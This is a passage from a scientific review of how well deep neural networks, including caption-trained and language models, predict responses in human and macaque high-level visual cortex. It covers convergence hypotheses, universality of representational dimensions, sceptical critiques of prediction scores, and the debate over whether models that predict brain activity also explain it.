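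Simkova and colleagues used both sets of judgements to predict the NSD participants' brain responses in a searchlight analysis. The two resulting maps were very similar and covered middle and high-level visual areas, with peak correlations of 0.363 for the photograph judgements and 0.353 for the caption judgements. The caption judgements still predicted brain responses when they came only from people who had not yet seen the pictures. Each set predicted a little variance that the other did not, at most 2.5% for captions and 3.7% for photographs, but neither contribution was significant after correction for the number of locations tested.

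The judgements also matched caption-trained networks better than they matched the networks' category-trained counterparts, AlexNet or the self-supervised DINOv2. Similarly, Bavaresco and colleagues found that some caption embeddings matched the NSD participants' own judgements of 100 photographs better than any of the image networks did.

These results suggest that a short caption preserves most of the information that determines how similar two scenes seem to people, and that the same similarities appear in their visual cortex. It remains possible that participants silently captioned the pictures in the scanner, or that people who read the captions imagined the scenes. Simkova and colleagues think imagery cannot be the whole explanation, because MPNet has no visual experience and showed similar patterns. The choice of pictures may also have increased the agreement. Allen and colleagues selected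 these 100 photographs to spread as widely as possible across a space of caption embeddings, so the scenes differ in ways that captions capture well. The agreement might be weaker for more similar scenes, such as 100 photographs of kitchens.

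## The view that different networks and the brain converge on the same dimensions

The task-learning and language views each give one kind of training a special role, but several results described earlier fit neither view well. Self-supervised networks match object areas about as well as classifiers do, and text-only models match much of the same cortex. The third view is that the common factor is the regular structure of natural images, which comes from the world that produces them. Any system that learns enough from these images may come to represent that structure in much the same way. The architecture and training objective would then affect how fully a network captures the structure, but not what the structure is.

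Image networks tend to converge in their first layers, which develop edge and colour filters like those of V1 neurons whatever the networks are trained to do. In *On the universality of neural codes in vision*, Guth and Ménard found that the weights of networks trained on different image classification datasets also had similar summary statistics. It is harder to tell whether networks converge in their later layers, which match high-level visual cortex.

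### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known version of this view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained with different objectives and data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of one world, and they argue that larger networks trained on more data and more tasks recover more of that world.

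Huh and colleagues measured convergence by comparing nearest neighbours. For each image, they listed the images whose embeddings were closest to it in one network, did the same for a second network, and calculated the share of neighbours the two lists had in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many visual tasks had similar neighbourhoods, while the weaker ones differed from one another. They then compared vision networks given Wikipedia images with language models given the images' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision networks.

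The highest overlap between a vision network and a language model was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was a strong match. They used lists of 10 neighbours from 1,024 images, so the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours in 10. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the overlap is far above chance, but the two networks are far from having the same representation.

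Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which rules out many complicated ones that would fit the data equally well.

They also offer a mathematical account of the endpoint, for an idealised world made up of discrete events. Suppose that a network like SimCLR learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Its best solution is to make the product of two embeddings equal, up to a constant, to the observations' pointwise mutual information:

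PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If beaches appear in 2% of scenes, surfboards in 1%, and both in 0.5%, they occur together 25 times as often as expected by chance, so the PMI is log 25, or about 3.2. If each event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures co-occur as often as their descriptions do. An image network and a text network would then learn the same similarities even if they were trained separately.

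Real captions don't meet this condition. Many pictures fit the same caption, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that representations of two inputs can converge only as far as the inputs share information. In a preliminary test, language and vision networks matched more closely when captions were denser. Consistent with this, Bavaresco and colleagues found that longer machine-written captions predict brain responses better than COCO's captions, although the two sets also differed in other ways.

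Huh and colleagues discuss the brain only briefly, suggesting that brains and networks both have to extract the structure underlying images, sounds and text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis by treating brain activity as another projection of the same reality, alongside images and text. Whatever pushes networks towards the shared representation should then also bring them closer to the brain. This prediction overlaps with the task-learning view, since Huh and colleagues also think that learning tasks helps cause convergence. But on their account, it should not much matter which tasks a network learns, as long as it learns enough varied ones.

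### Scoring every dimension

Comparing whole networks cannot show which of their features match the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, therefore split the networks into more than 200,000 separate dimensions and measured how widely other networks share each one and how well brain activity predicts it.

They first took each feature's maximum response across the image, which discards the feature's location, then ran principal component analysis on each layer's responses to 72,128 COCO photographs and kept every component. Each component is one dimension, d, and the components of a layer are orthogonal. The scores come from 872 other photographs, which all eight NSD participants had seen at least once.

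For universality, Chen and Bonner used ridge regression to predict a dimension's values from the combined layers of another network. They measured the correlation, r, between predicted and actual values on images left out of the fitting, and repeated this with each of the m other networks in the set:

universality(d) = median(r(d, 1), r(d, 2), …, r(d, m))

For brain similarity, they predicted the same dimension from the fMRI responses of each of the n participants, here eight:

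brain similarity(d) = mean(r(d, 1), r(d, 2), …, r(d, n))

This is the reverse of an ordinary encoding model, so even dimensions that such a model would ignore get a score.

Chen and Bonner compared networks within four sets. The first contained copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. The second contained 19 networks with different architectures, all trained on ImageNet classification. The third contained networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks, from classification to solving jigsaw puzzles. The fourth contained untrained networks. The last two columns give the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity, before and after controlling for each component's rank by variance.

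| Set | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | After controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different architectures | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Different tasks | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In the trained sets, most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures. A small group scored high on both, and almost none were similar to the brain but specific to a few networks. The near absence of such dimensions is the most direct evidence for the view. If brain-like features required a particular architecture or task, the brain should share many dimensions that only some networks learned. Chen and Bonner found the same pattern in every participant and in several visual regions. It also held when they matched each dimension to its single best predictor instead of using regression.

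Controlling for rank matters because the components with the most variance tend to be both the most universal and the most similar to the brain. Part of the raw correlation could therefore arise only because networks and brains share their largest components. With rank controlled, the correlations fell by roughly 40% to 50% but remained clearly above zero, so among components of similar rank, the more universal ones still tended to be more similar to the brain.

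The untrained networks have the highest correlation in the table, but their most universal dimensions were much less similar to the brain than those of trained networks. A rank correlation measures only whether universality and brain similarity rise together, not how high they go. Brain similarity rose steeply at the top of the universality scale in trained networks, but only gently in untrained ones. Random filters produce some common dimensions simply because natural images have common statistics. Learning therefore contributes something that random filters do not, as the task-learning view also predicts.

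Each regression is fitted to about 700 of the 872 images, so it may miss a shared dimension that depends on many weak features. Some dimensions that appear specific to one network may therefore be shared. Universality also depends on which networks are in the set. Chen and Bonner point out that if every network had learned to count red pixels, that useless feature would have a universality score close to 1. Their networks were all ordinary computer vision models trained on natural images. In a preliminary test with four networks trained on different kinds of images, including faces and places, the networks still shared some dimensions, and these again matched the brain best.

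### What the shared dimensions contain

Chen and Bonner examined the next-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks. The 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food. RSA gave a correlation of 0.37 between these dimensions and the averaged embeddings of the photographs' captions. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks. Caption embeddings may therefore match high-level visual cortex partly because they capture distinctions that image networks learn without captions. Chen and Bonner leave open whether language models learn the same dimensions.

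Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, compared 162 vision networks on 22,248 photographs of objects from the THINGS database. They calculated how similar each network's embeddings were for every pair of images, then reduced each network's similarities to 50 dimensions. Each image has a weight of zero or more on each dimension, so a dimension can be interpreted by looking at the images with the highest weights. For every pair of networks, they matched the dimensions one to one. They then scored each dimension by its average agreement with its matches in the other networks, corrected for chance.

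The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, and the highest was about 64% of the agreement between repeated runs on a single network. Online workers labelled 1,059 of the dimensions. They labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions neither semantic nor visual, meaning they could see no clear theme, compared with 4% of the most universal. They labelled 80% of the most universal dimensions either semantic or both semantic and visual. The most universal dimensions also separated object categories, while the least universal varied mostly among pictures of the same category.

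Neither a network's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how universal its dimensions were (correlations of 0.08 and −0.04). Architecture and the amount of training data made no significant difference either. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. But the training task mattered in one of their comparisons. Among 25 networks that shared an architecture and a set of indoor photographs, those trained on semantic tasks had the most universal dimensions and those trained on two-dimensional tasks had the fewest. Learning from natural images was therefore not enough on its own to produce many universal dimensions, at least with such a narrow set of pictures.

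The more universal a network's dimensions were, the better the network predicted recordings from macaque IT (a correlation of 0.74 across networks) and human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Mahner and colleagues also split each network's dimensions into a more and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted 42% of the human choices and the other half 37%, while chance was 33%. Macaques have no language, so the IT result makes it unlikely that these dimensions match the brain only because people name objects.

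All of this evidence is correlational. Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, came closer to an experiment by choosing stimuli that networks represented similarly or differently. For both images and sentences, the networks matched the brain better on the stimuli they represented similarly. The view predicts this result, and differences between networks can't explain it because the same networks were used for both sets of stimuli. But images on which networks agree may also be unusually clear or typical, and the brain may respond to them more consistently for that reason.

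### Few dimensions or many

Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its 10 most universal dimensions, then to its top five. They used RSA to compare the similarities between images in the network with those in visual cortex, on images not used to choose the layer. Surprisingly, the trained networks' scores did not fall, and on average rose slightly. The remaining hundreds or thousands of dimensions therefore contribute almost nothing to a typical RSA match.

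Earlier work from the same laboratory seems to imply the opposite. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, examined 568 layers of convolutional networks and calculated the effective dimensionality of each, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of a layer's variance. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, then

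effective dimensionality = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The value is 3 if three components share the variance equally and 1 if one component has all of it, however many features the layer has.

Elmoznino and Bonner found that layers with higher effective dimensionality better predicted activity in macaque IT and the human lateral occipital area, although earlier theories had led them to expect that good models would compress images into a few dimensions. The result held among layers at the same depth, and separately among supervised, self-supervised and untrained networks. They scored the predictions on images left out of the fitting, so overfitting does not explain it. High-dimensional networks were also better at learning new categories from 50 examples each.

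Both findings can hold mainly because an encoding model predicts better when the network represents a wider variety of image properties. Suppose that an area responds to 20 of 1,000 possible properties. A network that represents 100 properties chosen at random will include about two of the 20, while one that represents 500 will include about 10, and the regression can give the other 490 weights near zero. Elmoznino and Bonner stress that high-dimensional networks should predict the brain better even if the brain's code is low-dimensional, so their result does not measure the dimensionality of visual cortex.

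RSA scores depend mostly on the dimensions with the most variance. Most of the universal dimensions are among these, so a handful of them can account for the score. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) uses the same reasoning to reconcile Chen and Bonner's result with evidence that networks have many dimensions that the brain lacks. Networks have a long tail of dimensions that each have little variance and barely affect RSA scores, so a few shared dimensions can coexist with many that are specific to one network.

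This does not explain everything, because Elmoznino and Bonner also found that higher effective dimensionality went with better RSA scores, and extra dimensions can lower an RSA score. But they compared different networks, whereas Chen and Bonner compared each network with a trimmed version of itself. Networks with richer representations may also have better leading dimensions, which would explain both results.

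Mahner and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that a shared core dominates each network. Removing a universal dimension from a network's set of 50 reduced the fit to its similarity structure no more than removing a dimension specific to that network. Principal components are ordered by variance and Mahner and colleagues' dimensions are not, so whether the shared part dominates a network depends on how researchers divide its representation into dimensions.

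According to Elmoznino and Bonner, a preprint by Conwell and colleagues found no relationship between effective dimensionality and the prediction of visual cortex across a varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner replied that architecture and normalisation change effective dimensionality for reasons unrelated to learning, so researchers should compare only networks of similar design. Conwell and colleagues had also counted variation across positions in the image, which Elmoznino and Bonner had averaged away. The reply is reasonable, but it means that effective dimensionality may help explain differences among similar convolutional networks without explaining why very different networks match the brain.

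Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, used a different kind of dimensionality and found that lower was better. Instead of the whole set of images, they looked at the neighbourhood around each one. If T(j) is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from K neighbours is

local dimension = 1 / [average of log(T(K)/T(j)) for j = 1 to K − 1]

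For points along a line, the four nearest distances might be 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives an estimated dimension of about 1.3. For points spread over a plane, they might be 2, 2.8, 3.5 and 4, which gives about 2.5. With so few neighbours, the estimate is a little high. In high dimensions, most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance. Yu and colleagues averaged the estimates over all images.

Among ConvNeXts, a family of modern convolutional networks, those with lower local dimension tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, match the most accurate network more closely and predict NSD responses better. This need not conflict with Elmoznino and Bonner's finding. A network can spread its categories out in many directions, which raises effective dimensionality, while the images within each category vary in only a few, which lowers local dimension.

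Yu and colleagues describe the effect as local because the correlations generally weakened as they enlarged the neighbourhood. But when they extended the analysis to four architecture families, they used 50 neighbours for comparisons between networks and 1,000 for comparisons with the brain, because those sizes had worked best earlier. So the relevant neighbourhoods for the brain may not be very small. Networks from the same architecture family matched each other much better than networks from different families, so the convergence is at most partial.

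### Disputes over convergence

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure similarity. Measures that compare all the similarities at once can give a positive score even to unrelated networks, and the score rises with the number of features relative to the number of images. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs. Larger networks are usually wider and deeper, so they can appear to converge when they have not.

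To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions and recalculated the scores, searching for the best layers again each time. They set the zero point at a level that the shuffled data rarely exceeded. They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language networks. The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable networks thus agreed more on which images were close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

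Gröger and colleagues describe this as refining the hypothesis, not refuting it, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that performance is linked to similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to.

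Chen and Bonner's universality scores are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from predictions on new images, where an unrelated network should score about zero on average however many features it has. Mahner and colleagues corrected their scores for chance. Both studies therefore still support shared dimensions, but Mahner and colleagues found no sign that larger or more accurate networks share more of them.

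Other critics accept that the representations are similar but dispute the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that Huh and colleagues formalise reality as a probability distribution over events, and that representations cannot converge on a distribution because it is not a representation. This objection is partly met because Huh and colleagues define the endpoint mathematically as a set of similarities equal to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between events, although they present this endpoint as only one candidate.

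*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to horses and also to cows seen in the dark, we cannot tell from its correlations alone whether it represents horses or "horses, or cows in the dark". Similarly, two networks and a brain area could all respond to beach photographs, one because of the sand, another because of the bright horizon and the third because of the place. The similarities measured in all three systems would agree on ordinary photographs, where these properties occur together. The paper suggests studying how a system uses a representation in a task as well as what the representation correlates with.

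Mineault notes that if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, and networks converged exactly on the brain's representations, neuroscientists could best understand the brain by waiting for better networks. He treats convergence as the default and argues that researchers should concentrate on where networks and brains differ. The networks' best predictions still account for only about half of the variance in IT neurons, and he sees no sign that training on larger and more varied datasets will close the gap.

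## The view that high prediction scores do not show a shared representation

The task-learning, language and convergence views differ on why networks match high-level visual cortex, but all three rest on the assumption that a high score reflects something the network and the cortex have in common. Sceptics mostly accept the scores, but argue that predicting an area's responses does not show that a network represents scenes as the area does.

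### How different features can produce a good score

The argument starts from the fact that many properties occur together in natural photographs. For example, animals have animal shapes, and most also have fur. A brain area could respond to the shape and a network to the fur, and their responses to these photographs would still rise and fall together.

Suppose a voxel responds only to animal shapes, and a network feature responds only to fur. Half of the photographs show an animal. Fur appears in 90% of these and in 10% of the others, where it belongs to rugs and winter coats. The feature then correlates at 0.8 with the voxel's noise-free response and accounts for 64% of the variance in that response, although the voxel does not respond to fur.

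Regression makes this confound harder to notice because it can add up thousands of features that are each only slightly correlated with whatever drives the voxel. Testing on new images guards against fitting noise, but the new images usually come from the same collection and contain the same correlations. To separate the effects of fur and shape, researchers would need pictures in which the two vary independently, such as bronze horses and furry cushions, so that the correlation falls to about zero.

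Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for this view in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They distinguish controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property of the pictures and compares the results, from what they call prediction-based experiments, in which the pictures vary in many ways at once and each network gets one score averaged over all of them. Brain-Score and most of the studies described so far are prediction-based. Bowers and colleagues borrow an analogy from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock predicts a mechanical clock perfectly, but looking inside one reveals nothing about how the other works.

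Their most direct evidence comes from networks that learned a shortcut planted in their training pictures. Members of the group added a small patch of pixels to pictures like those in Brain-Score, at a position that indicated the object's category, and the network learned to sort the pictures by the patch. In some arrangements, the distances between patch positions followed the distances between the categories in macaque IT. The network's RSA score with IT then came close to that of a network trained on ImageNet and adapted to the unaltered pictures. Regression scores also rose sharply when the pictures contained the patches, wherever the patches were.

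The RSA result proves that a good score is possible without shared visual features, but not that such scores are common with natural photographs. The arrangement had to follow the IT recordings, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The regression result, unpublished when the article appeared, is more worrying because it needed no special arrangement. It probably arose because the patches signalled the category and IT neurons respond partly by category. But category information cannot fully explain a typical match, because Yamins and colleagues' hypothetical model with perfect category labels predicted IT significantly less well than their network did.

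Bowers and colleagues also collected evidence that ordinary trained networks rely on different features from people:

- **Texture.** Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another. People call a cat with an elephant's skin a cat. A network labelled it an elephant with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. CORnet-S, which did well on Brain-Score, also relies mostly on texture.
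- **Overall shape.** People recognise a silhouette with a jittered outline more easily than one with its parts rearranged. Networks do better with the rearranged parts.
- **Relations between parts.** People learned simple line figures and then often mistook a new figure for an old one if its lines had kept their relations, such as one being above another. They rarely did so if a line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. Networks made both mistakes, even after training on such relations.

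These tests show what a network's final answer depends on. An encoding model uses an earlier layer, which may contain information about shape that the final answer barely uses. A network that classifies by texture could therefore predict a shape-selective voxel because that layer represents shape, and only a test on the layer could show whether this is so.

Other objections concern the benchmarks. In 2023, Brain-Score's IT score relied on five studies that together used three monkeys and two very similar sets of pictures. Networks' scores on its two sets of V1 recordings correlated at only 0.42. One small network ranked in the top 10 on one set, with a score of 0.783, and outside the top 110 on the other, with 0.245. Networks with very different designs also often score about the same, as in the comparison of 224 networks covered in the next section. When a network falls short of the noise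 ceiling, the size of the gap does not show whether to change its architecture, training pictures or objective.

Another reason Bowers and colleagues doubt the task-learning view is that evolution rarely shapes a system for one purpose from the start. The human spine, for example, is prone to injury because it is a modified version of a spine that suited four-legged animals. The visual system may similarly reflect many pressures other than naming objects. If so, there is no particular reason to expect a network optimised for classification to learn the same features.

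### The replies

The journal published the article with commentaries, several of which accepted much of its criticism but not its proposed remedy. In *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, Summerfield and Thompson (2023) agreed that networks often miss known constraints on perception. They wanted to keep deep learning but change the stimuli and tasks to resemble the problems vision evolved to solve, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) went further than Bowers and colleagues in one respect, arguing that the mismatch between human and network visual strategies was getting worse as networks grew. They proposed better training data and learning algorithms.

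Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general modelling framework for psychology. Because networks can represent so much, researchers can use them to study the whole range of representations behind human cognition and still examine individual findings. A theory built to explain one illusion or experiment does not allow this.

The sharpest reply, *Let's move forward* (2023), accused Bowers and colleagues of avoiding public benchmarks, favouring a separate model for each phenomenon and disputing the leading models without producing alternatives. It also set out plans for adding new comparisons with humans to Brain-Score.

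The complaint that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative models is only partly fair. They name several, including one that describes objects as arrangements of simple parts and another that groups the elements of a display as people do. These explain some findings that networks do not. But the parts-based models cannot take a photograph as input, so they make no prediction about how the FFA or PPA will respond to an NSD picture. Still, adding experiments to a benchmark does not answer the criticism if the benchmark averages over the conditions. Brain-Score already included Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of photographs with line drawings, but combined the results into one number, which hid the effect of the drawings.

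Since then, the two camps have moved closer on method. CCN's *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2026), the programme of a computational neuroscience conference, lists both Bowers and Martin Schrimpf, who led the original Brain-Score paper, among the organisers of a debate on whether the field is using the right methods. In a review summarised in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte accept that very different models can look equally consistent with the data because networks are flexible. They recommend testing the models on pictures chosen because the models disagree about them, as described in the section on tests built to separate networks from brains.

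### Real and artificial objects

Researchers can test whether a match depends on the pictures by changing them. In *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with fMRI responses from three experiments, each with six or ten participants. The networks ranged from AlexNet to the 101-layer ResNet-101 and included CORnet-S. Participants saw pictures in blocks of one category, which gives a stronger signal than showing single pictures. The eight categories of real objects included faces, houses, cats and scissors. The researchers filtered some pictures to keep only fine or only coarse detail, and in one experiment they added nine categories of artificial objects.

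Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam used RSA to test whether any layer of a network matched a brain area as well as the participants matched one another, which they called fully capturing the area. For ordinary pictures of real objects, three networks fully captured the early visual areas, but no network fully captured either of the two higher object areas, which lie on the side and underside of the brain where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. For artificial objects, no network fully captured the early areas, and only one fully captured the higher ones. Architecture, recurrent connections and training on pictures with altered textures made little difference.

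Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found that, for ordinary pictures, early layers matched early visual areas and late layers matched late ones in 10 of the 14 networks in their first experiment and 13 of 14 in their second. Bowers and colleagues cite the study as a failure to find this order, but it was the strength of the match that fell short, as a late layer can resemble a late area more than it resembles V1 and still resemble it poorly.

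Their measure was strict because it involved no fitting. Networks often have the right features in the wrong proportions, which may account for some of the shortfall in higher areas. Averaging the pictures in each category also left only 28 pairs of categories to compare. Both points are reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap, though neither explains why the same measure showed a full match in early areas for real objects but not for artificial ones.

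The finding is about convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, which are an earlier generation. Some later networks do better in higher visual areas, where Doerig and colleagues' caption-trained networks outscored 13 others, including CORnet-S, under plain RSA. But in Bavaresco and colleagues' 2026 comparison, neither recent image networks nor caption embeddings accounted for half of the explainable variance in the similarity patterns of the face, body and place areas. Mineault notes that networks' scores on Brain-Score's vision benchmarks have stayed at similar levels for ten years. These comparisons used natural photographs or pictures of real objects, so they do not show whether newer networks also do better with artificial objects.

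*Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* (van Dyck and Dobs, 2026) suggests that one difference between the brain and neural networks is what makes a category stand out. Van Dyck and Dobs used fMRI responses from three people to pictures of hundreds of kinds of object from the THINGS database. They scored each category by how strongly it engaged selective features in the brain and in the later layers of networks. Faces, bodies and scenes scored high in the brain, as expected, and so did some categories not previously known to be selective. The brain's ranking of categories agreed only moderately with the networks' rankings.

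They then predicted each category's score from a set of object properties derived from human behaviour. A few mostly semantic properties explained the brain's scores, but more properties, mostly visual, were needed to explain the networks' scores. Van Dyck and Dobs conclude that visual cortex favours categories that matter to people, while networks favour those that look distinctive.

This seems to conflict with the convergence view. Mahner and colleagues had found that the dimensions most widely shared among networks were mostly semantic. Both results could be right, because networks may share semantic dimensions but respond most selectively to visual ones. But van Dyck and Dobs used data from only three participants and presented their result as a conference poster. The properties also came from human judgements, which alone may make them describe human brains better than networks.

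### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Encoding scores, RSA and principal component analysis all give more weight to signals that vary more. This makes sense if the signals that vary most also matter most to the system. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Representation Biases*, using small networks whose task they had designed and so knew completely.

Each network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to give two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer was the value of one input. The hard answer was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which no weighted sum of those inputs can determine. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on new examples. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard answer only about 5%.

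Lampinen and colleagues describe two main causes. The first is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the activity. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that a network can compute the hard feature in many ways at once, which spreads the computation over many directions, each with little variance.

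Under RSA, networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look much like one another, although they had all learned the same thing. RSA scores can therefore be high for systems that compute different things and low for systems that compute the same thing.

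If a face area worked like these networks, a model with only the easy feature, such as the distinction between animate and inanimate things, could explain about half of the area's variance. Adding the hard feature, such as the differences between individual faces, would explain only about five percentage points more, even though the area depended on both equally. This imbalance may be why Konkle and Alvarez's networks matched the brain so much better on pictures that mixed animals with objects than on inanimate objects alone.

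Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers given images and text, so the effect is not limited to toy tasks. They did not test whether the brain has the same bias. They also describe the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating correctly with encrypted data whose arrangement reveals nothing about the calculation.

### When scores may be too low

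Low scores are also ambiguous. A network can represent more features than it has units (its artificial neurons) by letting each unit respond to several unrelated features, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. This is called superposition, and it works because most features are absent from most images, so features that share a unit rarely occur together. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, argue that two systems that combine the same features differently in their units will appear less alike than they are.

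The arithmetic is simplest for measures that pair up individual units, which can score far below 1 even when both systems represent every feature. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. If a unit in one system responds to a single feature, and a unit in the other responds equally to that feature and two more, their responses correlate at 1/√3, or about 0.58. With n features in the mixture, the correlation is 1/√n. If one unit mixes features 1 and 2 equally and the other mixes features 2 and 3 equally, the correlation is 0.5.

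To test this, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to reproduce 64 features with only 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights, but they mixed their shared features in different ways, and almost all units had a best match below 0.5 in the other network. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of numbers. Only a few of these numbers are non-zero at a time, so each tends to stand for one feature.

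Comparing these lists instead of the original units raised the score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units. The score fell for the networks with 8 units, probably because the two networks had few features in common. Autoencoders with random weights controlled for the extra numbers. Longon and colleagues found similar gains in the deep layers of image classifiers trained from different starting weights.

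Linear regression can undo some mixing because it can combine units freely, but it cannot undo all of it when there are more features than units. Longon and colleagues found that regression scores also rose, but only when the separated features of one network were used to predict the original units of the other. Scores between networks and human voxels in NSD rose as well. A voxel pools many neurons, so it presumably mixes features too.

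This makes a low score weaker evidence of a real difference, including for some of the shortfall in higher areas. It does not solve the fur problem, because a feature separated out of a mixture can still be merely correlated with the one the brain uses. The autoencoder is also nonlinear, so, like an attention readout, it contributes to the score that is credited to the network.

### Prediction and explanation

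The same dispute has broadened because several teams have begun to train large networks directly on brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models of human or mouse brains this year, on budgets of tens of millions of dollars. The teams are betting that the models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange between Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

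According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Featured Panel Sessions* (2026), Brunton argues that brains evolved to control bodies, so studying neural computation without a body limits what researchers can learn. The Transmitter's essay *Breaking the jar* makes the same case and names three features of animal intelligence that models should adopt: feedback, body mechanics, and modularity.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, then trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, but the combination is biologically meaningless and teaches nothing about either animal. The trained network in the middle compensated for everything that was wrong on either side. A regression from a vision network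 to voxels has a similar role, but it is much less powerful because it is usually linear and has to predict responses to new images.

The argument about bodies partly applies to visual cortex. NSD participants lay still in a scanner, so their data cannot show what scene areas do when a person walks through a room, or what body areas do when a person reaches out to someone. Two systems could match during passive viewing and differ in everything the visual system does to guide action. This limits how far we can generalize the match, but it does not show that the match during passive viewing is spurious.

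Mineault answers that work on large models is producing data and tools with which prediction leads to insight into mechanisms. He acknowledges several differences between networks and brains, including evidence that brain activity predicts networks less well than networks predict brain activity. In the work on face areas described earlier, a good predictor let Khosla and Wehbe test a network that had never been shown a face, which is impossible with human volunteers because they grow up seeing faces.

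Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes a similar approach for pretrained models, including language models. These models were not built to explain the brain, but researchers can alter them and study the effects, as biologists do with fruit flies. One way to make them more useful for such studies is to train them further on brain activity recorded during a natural task.

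Mineault's and Toneva's proposals both depend on results from the model holding in the brain, which Bowers and colleagues dispute. If a network predicts an animal-selective voxel's response by detecting fur, a simulated experiment will wrongly suggest that the voxel also responds to furry cushions. A high score on natural photographs would not expose this error, but scanning people for an hour while they view pictures of furry cushions would.

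## Whether some model families match the brain better

The four views differ on which networks should match high-level visual cortex best. If the match comes from learning the tasks that brains learn, networks trained on those tasks should score highest. If high-level cortex uses a language-like format, networks trained with captions should score highest. If all capable networks converge, the training objective should make little difference. Sceptics also expect near-ties, because they think a regression can get a good score from almost any rich set of features. A tie therefore fits both the convergence view and the sceptics' view, and its value as evidence depends on the measure used.

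Most comparisons of model families use networks that engineers built for other purposes. CLIP and a standard ImageNet classifier differ in objective, number of training images and often architecture. If CLIP predicts brain responses better, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Changing one thing at a time

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, tried to separate these causes. Among 224 networks, they compared groups that differed only in architecture, only in objective or only in training images. They scored each network on NSD with plain RSA, then again after reweighting its features by regression. This took 50,300 similarity analyses and 1.8 billion regressions, because each voxel needs its own regression for each layer of each network.

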